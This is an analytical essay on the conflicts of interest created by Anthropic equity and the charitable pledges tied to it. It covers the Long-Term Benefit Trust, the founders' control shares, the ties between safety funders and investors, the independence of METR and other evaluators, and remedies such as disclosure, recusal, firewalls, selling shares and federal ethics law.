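With the 3:1 match, a 20% fall in the share price would cost the employee $400,000 instead of $800,000, but it would also cost their chosen charities $1.6 million. Whether the pledge reduces the conflict depends on how much the employee cares about those charities. If they value a dollar for charity at *w* times a dollar for themselves, the stake they care about goes from $4 million to $2 million + *w* × $8 million, which is larger whenever *w* is above 0.25. A pledge with a generous match therefore reduces the conflict most for employees who care least about the charities,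 and they are presumably the least likely to sign one.

The employee who played down the effect of equity had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of theirs. They argued that their colleagues owned vastly more equity and wanted to fund very similar causes, so even without any shares, they would have had about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If that's right, the pledge halves their private stake and barely changes the charitable one. But then no pay contract could make such a person neutral about Anthropic's success, which is more troubling than the employee seemed to think.

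How quickly shares are sold also matters, because a later fall in the price can't hurt a charity that has already sold them. A colleague in the same discussion believed that many Anthropic staff who could sell shares in earlier rounds had used the proceeds to exercise more stock options, because this could greatly increase what they could donate if the price rose. That may turn out to be excellent philanthropy, but in the meantime it ties them more closely to the share price.

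Binding pledges are also inflexible. The employee who had pledged half later wondered whether it had been a mistake, because the pledge doesn't allow political giving, which might do enough good to outweigh the tax advantages and the match.

### Putting disinterested people in charge

Anthropic's main structural response to this conflict of interest is to let its staff own equity but have the financially disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the number of trustees at five. The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic rights, so the trustees gain nothing from it when Anthropic grows. The trustees choose their own successors.

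This design is sensible because it gives power over the company's leadership to trustees who wouldn't lose money if a model never came out. Paying evaluators in cash can't do that. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors but can't order a delay, and most of what they learn about a model presumably comes from people who own shares.

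Two of Anthropic's directors also hold large stakes. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would each still own about $4 billion in shares at the offering price after giving away the 80% they have pledged.

According to the prospectus, the seven founders also jointly own a company that holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Like Class T, Class F has no economic rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculated that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep this control. They therefore don't need to keep their wealth to protect the company's mission, and could sell or donate much more of it without handing control to outside investors.

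Who can overrule the Trust has been unclear for years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the arrangement, explained that a supermajority of stockholders could override it, and that the required majority would grow over time. Shortly before the listing, Fortune (2026) covered a legal paper that made much the same point about investors. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation that October, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

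Under the prospectus, employees other than the founders also get votes. Anthropic gives them their own Class E shares, which have no economic rights and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. There are good reasons to have some check on five trustees who appoint their own successors, and employees may understand a model's dangers better than the trustees do. But if the Trust ever tried to replace the board to stop a profitable model, the people who could block it would own billions of dollars in Anthropic shares. The trustees might not even try if they expected to lose the vote.

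The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but sees it as a body more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own safety staff to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

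## Funders, advocates and outside evaluators with a stake in the labs

Anthropic's trustees could ask people outside the company whether a model is dangerous. The non-profit evaluator METR has had employee-like access to Anthropic since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wrote there that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Outsiders can meet that condition fairly easily and still have a stake in a lab's success. They may be married to a shareholder, work for a foundation that owns shares, or hope for donations from shareholders.

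### How much money is coming

Published estimates of Anthropic-related giving are closer than they appear. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion from the company and its employees. The same commitments are worth $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November and about $136 billion at the $83 offering price. None of these totals includes the founders' 80% pledge, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offering price. That figure is consistent with Fore's estimate of the founders' stakes.

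The table puts everything at the offering price.

| Source of donations | Approximate value at $83 a share | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by employees | $20 billion | Most holders can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on those pledges | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
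| Founders' 80% pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding; lock-up of up to a year |

These sums rise and fall with Anthropic's market value, which was about $1.5 trillion at the offering price. Nolan put it at $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and "closer to" $1 trillion by 28 November. The $1 trillion figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because it would require a share price of about $55 and the stock had closed at $87.64 five days earlier.

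Some of the giving already appears in Anthropic's accounts. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures the company showed prospective investors included a large non-cash charitable expense.

Much of this money will probably go to causes such as global health and animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field that, by rough estimates, spends $500 million a year outside the labs. Even 1% of the $248 billion in the table would cover about five years of that spending.

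The money can also influence people before it arrives. A charity hoping for a share of a revocable pledge has more reason to avoid offending the donor than one that has already received a gift and does not yet need another.

### Holden Karnofsky and his wife's equity

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who used to work at OpenAI. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI and disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI.

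In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety standards. He wrote that his wife had made a non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing the conflict. He added that he might only give advice, without formal powers, or might decide that he couldn't work on standards at all.

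Karnofsky left the equity out of another post because he expected readers to assume it. He added it when people objected but declined to give the amount, which he didn't think readers needed. But the amount matters, because a reader who imagines a few million dollars will discount his advice much less than one who imagines billions. At the offering price, his wife's stake was worth billions even after the pledge. The stake was worth far less in 2023, and shares in a private company are hard to value, but he could have given a percentage.

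Karnofsky also complained that people inferred his opinions from his marriage, for instance by assuming that he agreed with Anthropic on a specific issue. He said such guesses had been wrong more than once. The complaint is fair because a conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's argument but weak evidence of what they believe. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, which made his conflict more direct but also much easier for outsiders to see.

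### Early investors who fund AI safety

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told The New York Times the couple had moved the stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit.

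Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic posting on X, identified the non-profit as Good Ventures. He put its stake at more than $7.7 billion in September 2026, up from $500 million in early 2025. The spokesperson didn't name the recipient, so this is still a critic's estimate, but the size is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025, and a $500 million stake at that valuation would have grown to about $12 billion by the listing, ignoring dilution. If Good Ventures holds the shares, its tax returns should eventually show them, because US private foundations have to list their investments.

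After the transfer, the couple no longer stand to gain personally from the shares. But whichever non-profit now owns them can give away more if Anthropic does well, so the people who run it and those who hope for its grants have a reason to want the company to succeed.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to AI safety groups. Tallinn has described his investments in AI labs partly as a way to get safety concerns heard inside them. He later conceded that critics had a fair point if investors should choose a policy for everyone in their position rather than judge each investment separately. One safety-minded investor may make little difference to a funding round that would fill anyway, but many investors reasoning this way could together give a lab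 substantial money and credibility.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his writing on decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He mainly didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour "in my thoughts and speech". He didn't base his decision on the argument about policies, because he thought decision theory was too unsettled to apply to such cases. Refusing kept a stake from influencing his judgment, but he probably gave up a fortune he could have donated.

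Tallinn's stake hasn't made him a reliable defender of the labs. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 open letter, which asked all labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Like the measures in *Pacing the Frontier*, the pause would have applied to Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, but someone mainly interested in the value of his shares would still be unlikely to ask for it.

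### Whether the money softens criticism

Critics fear that people who depend on Anthropic money will go easy on Anthropic, attack OpenAI harder, and adjust their policy proposals to suit their donors. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an EA Forum post about the expected wealth, described how this could happen without any donor asking for it. People might avoid writing in favour of pausing AI for fear of irritating future funders. Grantmakers might stop recommending pause campaigns even to clients with no AI shares, in case their AI-industry clients felt they were indirectly funding the campaigns.

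Another commenter had talked to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor who later went to prison for fraud. He said that even after Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, he felt reluctant to insult him in case he became powerful again. This is only one person's account, but it's more believable because it's embarrassing to admit.

The evidence that the money has biased grants is weaker. Some critics accuse Open Philanthropy of neglecting people who want to stop the labs, and of preferring model evaluations that the labs would accept. They also offer other explanations, including fear of bad publicity, Moskovitz's politics, and friendships between the funder's staff and Anthropic's. Grant records could help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic wealth is biasing the field, groups that call for binding limits on labs should grow more slowly over the next few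 years than groups that evaluate models with the labs' cooperation. Even then, donors might have favored evaluations because they thought the work was better.

Several prominent safety advocates openly broke with Anthropic before it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI.

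Adler is an awkward case for the critics. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses as an example of the industry, EA charities and supposedly independent evaluators sharing staff. That description may be accurate, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting how Adler talks about Anthropic.

One sceptic on the EA Forum pointed out that big donors usually manage their own giving, so there may never be a single fund of Anthropic money for everyone to compete over. Thousands of donors with different views would each find it harder to punish a critic. But they would still share a financial interest in one company, and the public most needs outsiders to be candid about that company.

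Some people criticize Anthropic openly, so its money hasn't silenced the safety movement. But it's impossible to tell from these critics how many others stayed quiet, and someone who has already given up on funding from Anthropic's donors has little to lose by attacking the company.

### The dispute over METR

Bass argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic because METR's funders depend on the growth of Anthropic's stock. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism.

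METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. It does use a significant amount of free model access from the labs. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, staff are meant to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. METR discloses conflicts that it can't remove. In one report, which Gyges quotes, it said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to lab employees and that it worked from a shared office that also hosted some of those employees.

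The ban on employee donations is a serious safeguard, but it doesn't cover investors. METR's published list of supporters includes funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, and a grant from Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same 2021 round. Bass's more specific claim, that METR depends on Good Ventures, looks weaker. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list, and METR has reportedly tried to avoid their money because of conflicts of interest. Some of their money could still reach METR through pooled funds, and the list isn't complete.

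METR could answer much of this criticism by publishing how much of its budget comes from people who own lab equity. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same gap in the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He finds that the standard lets evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and complains that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

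METR's reliance on Anthropic for access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than its donors' shares in the company. Anthropic could withdraw that access directly, and METR couldn't do the assessment without it. A fall in Anthropic's stock would hurt some of METR's funders, but they might not cut their grants as a result.

Charging the labs for evaluations would reduce the need for donors but create a worse conflict. Barnes has written that METR has not taken payment from frontier labs for running evaluations, even though it competes with them for staff. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. It's right, because neither arrangement would let a lab both choose and pay its evaluator.

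Until such funding exists, evaluators could limit the share of their budget that comes from people with large AI holdings, as the commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed. The same commenter wanted funders to give sensitive organisations money for several years at a time. This is a good idea even for donors with no AI shares, because an evaluator that already has three years' funding can publish a harsh finding without worrying about next year's salaries.

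### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosure, or telling people about a stake while keeping it, is the easiest remedy, and Karnofsky and METR both use it. It depends on people knowing how much to discount advice from someone with a conflict. Loewenstein and Moore, who worked on the auditor experiments, tested this with Daylian Cain in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

Participants in the experiment guessed the value of coins in a jar they had seen briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate and others earned more if it was high. Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those rewarded for high guesses suggested $20 when their incentive was hidden. When the researchers disclosed that incentive to the guessers, the average suggestion rose to $24. The guessers discounted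 the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt less obliged to be fair once the other person had been warned. The participants were strangers with no reputation to protect, so the result doesn't show that Karnofsky's openness about his marriage made his advice worse. His readers could also check his arguments and compare them with other people's over several years.

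Disclosure may work better when the adviser can still get rid of the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they could. A funder who must publish a stake might decide to sell it, but a founder's spouse can't easily remove the conflict.

### Recusal and firewalls in a small field

Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has a stake. It works well when someone equally competent can take over, but AI safety often has no such person. Around 2024, Open Philanthropy's website listed only two grantmakers for technical AI safety. If one had to step aside, the other would decide alone, probably after years of working with that colleague.

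Strict recusal can also deprive good projects of money. For a time, Open Philanthropy reportedly didn't fund the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, because the center's founder had a personal tie to one of the grantmakers. Other donors had to make up the difference, which left them with less for everyone else. People also move between funders and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

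Funders could bring in reviewers from other fields, such as nuclear safety or auditing. These reviewers would know less about AI, but they could check whether a grantmaker had held Anthropic's critics and supporters to the same standard. That seems more realistic than replacing the grantmakers.

A firewall separates donors from the people who choose the grants, so that a donor with Anthropic shares can't veto a grant to an Anthropic critic. This would stop donors from giving instructions, but grantmakers would still know where the money came from and that more might follow. Blind trusts have a similar weakness, because a donor who puts Anthropic shares into one knows the trust holds them until the trustee sells them.

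### What selling would cost

Selling the shares and buying something unrelated to AI removes the financial conflict. The usual objection is that the seller will have less to donate later if Anthropic keeps growing.

Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares that are equally likely to double or halve in value. Keeping them would leave it with $12.5 billion on average, $2.5 billion more than selling now. But a foundation normally funds its best projects first, so each extra billion does less good than the one before. If doubling its budget would add as much good as halving it would take away, keeping the shares is worth exactly as much as having $10 billion in cash (½ log 20 + ½ log 5 = log 10). The foundation would then lose nothing by selling, and would gain if its new investments grew at all.

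The example depends on the odds. A donor who is very confident in Anthropic would still expect to lose something by selling, and selling a lot of stock quickly would push the price down. But many AI safety donors are heavily exposed to Anthropic, so their combined giving would rise and fall with its value. That makes the case for selling some of the stock fairly strong, even without the conflict of interest.

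What donors buy in place of Anthropic shares also matters. Some argue that other AI companies' shares, bought partly with borrowed money, would earn more than Anthropic's. That would replace a bias towards one lab with a bias towards the whole industry. A broad index fund also contains AI companies, but they make up a much smaller part of it.

### A binding rule and the removal of Collin Burns

US federal law is much stricter than anything AI safety funders have adopted. Under section 208 of the criminal code, executive branch officials commit a crime if they knowingly take part in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. These include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside organisation they work for and anyone they are negotiating a job with. There are exemptions for diversified funds and small holdings, and officials who have to sell can often defer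 capital gains tax.

A similar rule for AI safety would have kept Karnofsky out of decisions affecting Anthropic, regardless of what he disclosed. It would also cover a grantmaker whose foundation owns Anthropic shares, and the pending job offers that Bak-Coleman worries about. It wouldn't cover an evaluator who hopes that Anthropic's shareholders will donate. Funders could write most of the rule into employment contracts and enforce it by dismissal instead of prosecution, but they would need outside reviewers or more grantmakers to make the decisions that conflicted staff couldn't.

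Even people who give up their equity may not be trusted. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre. He reportedly gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. This is plausible, because section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, would have barred him from much of the centre's work if he had kept it. The government removed him within days because of his connection to Anthropic.

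Selling equity doesn't change where someone used to work or who their friends are. US ethics rules cover former employers separately. Officials must generally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part. If the head of a centre that tests Anthropic's models had stayed out of matters involving Anthropic for a year, somebody else would have had to make some of the centre's most important decisions.
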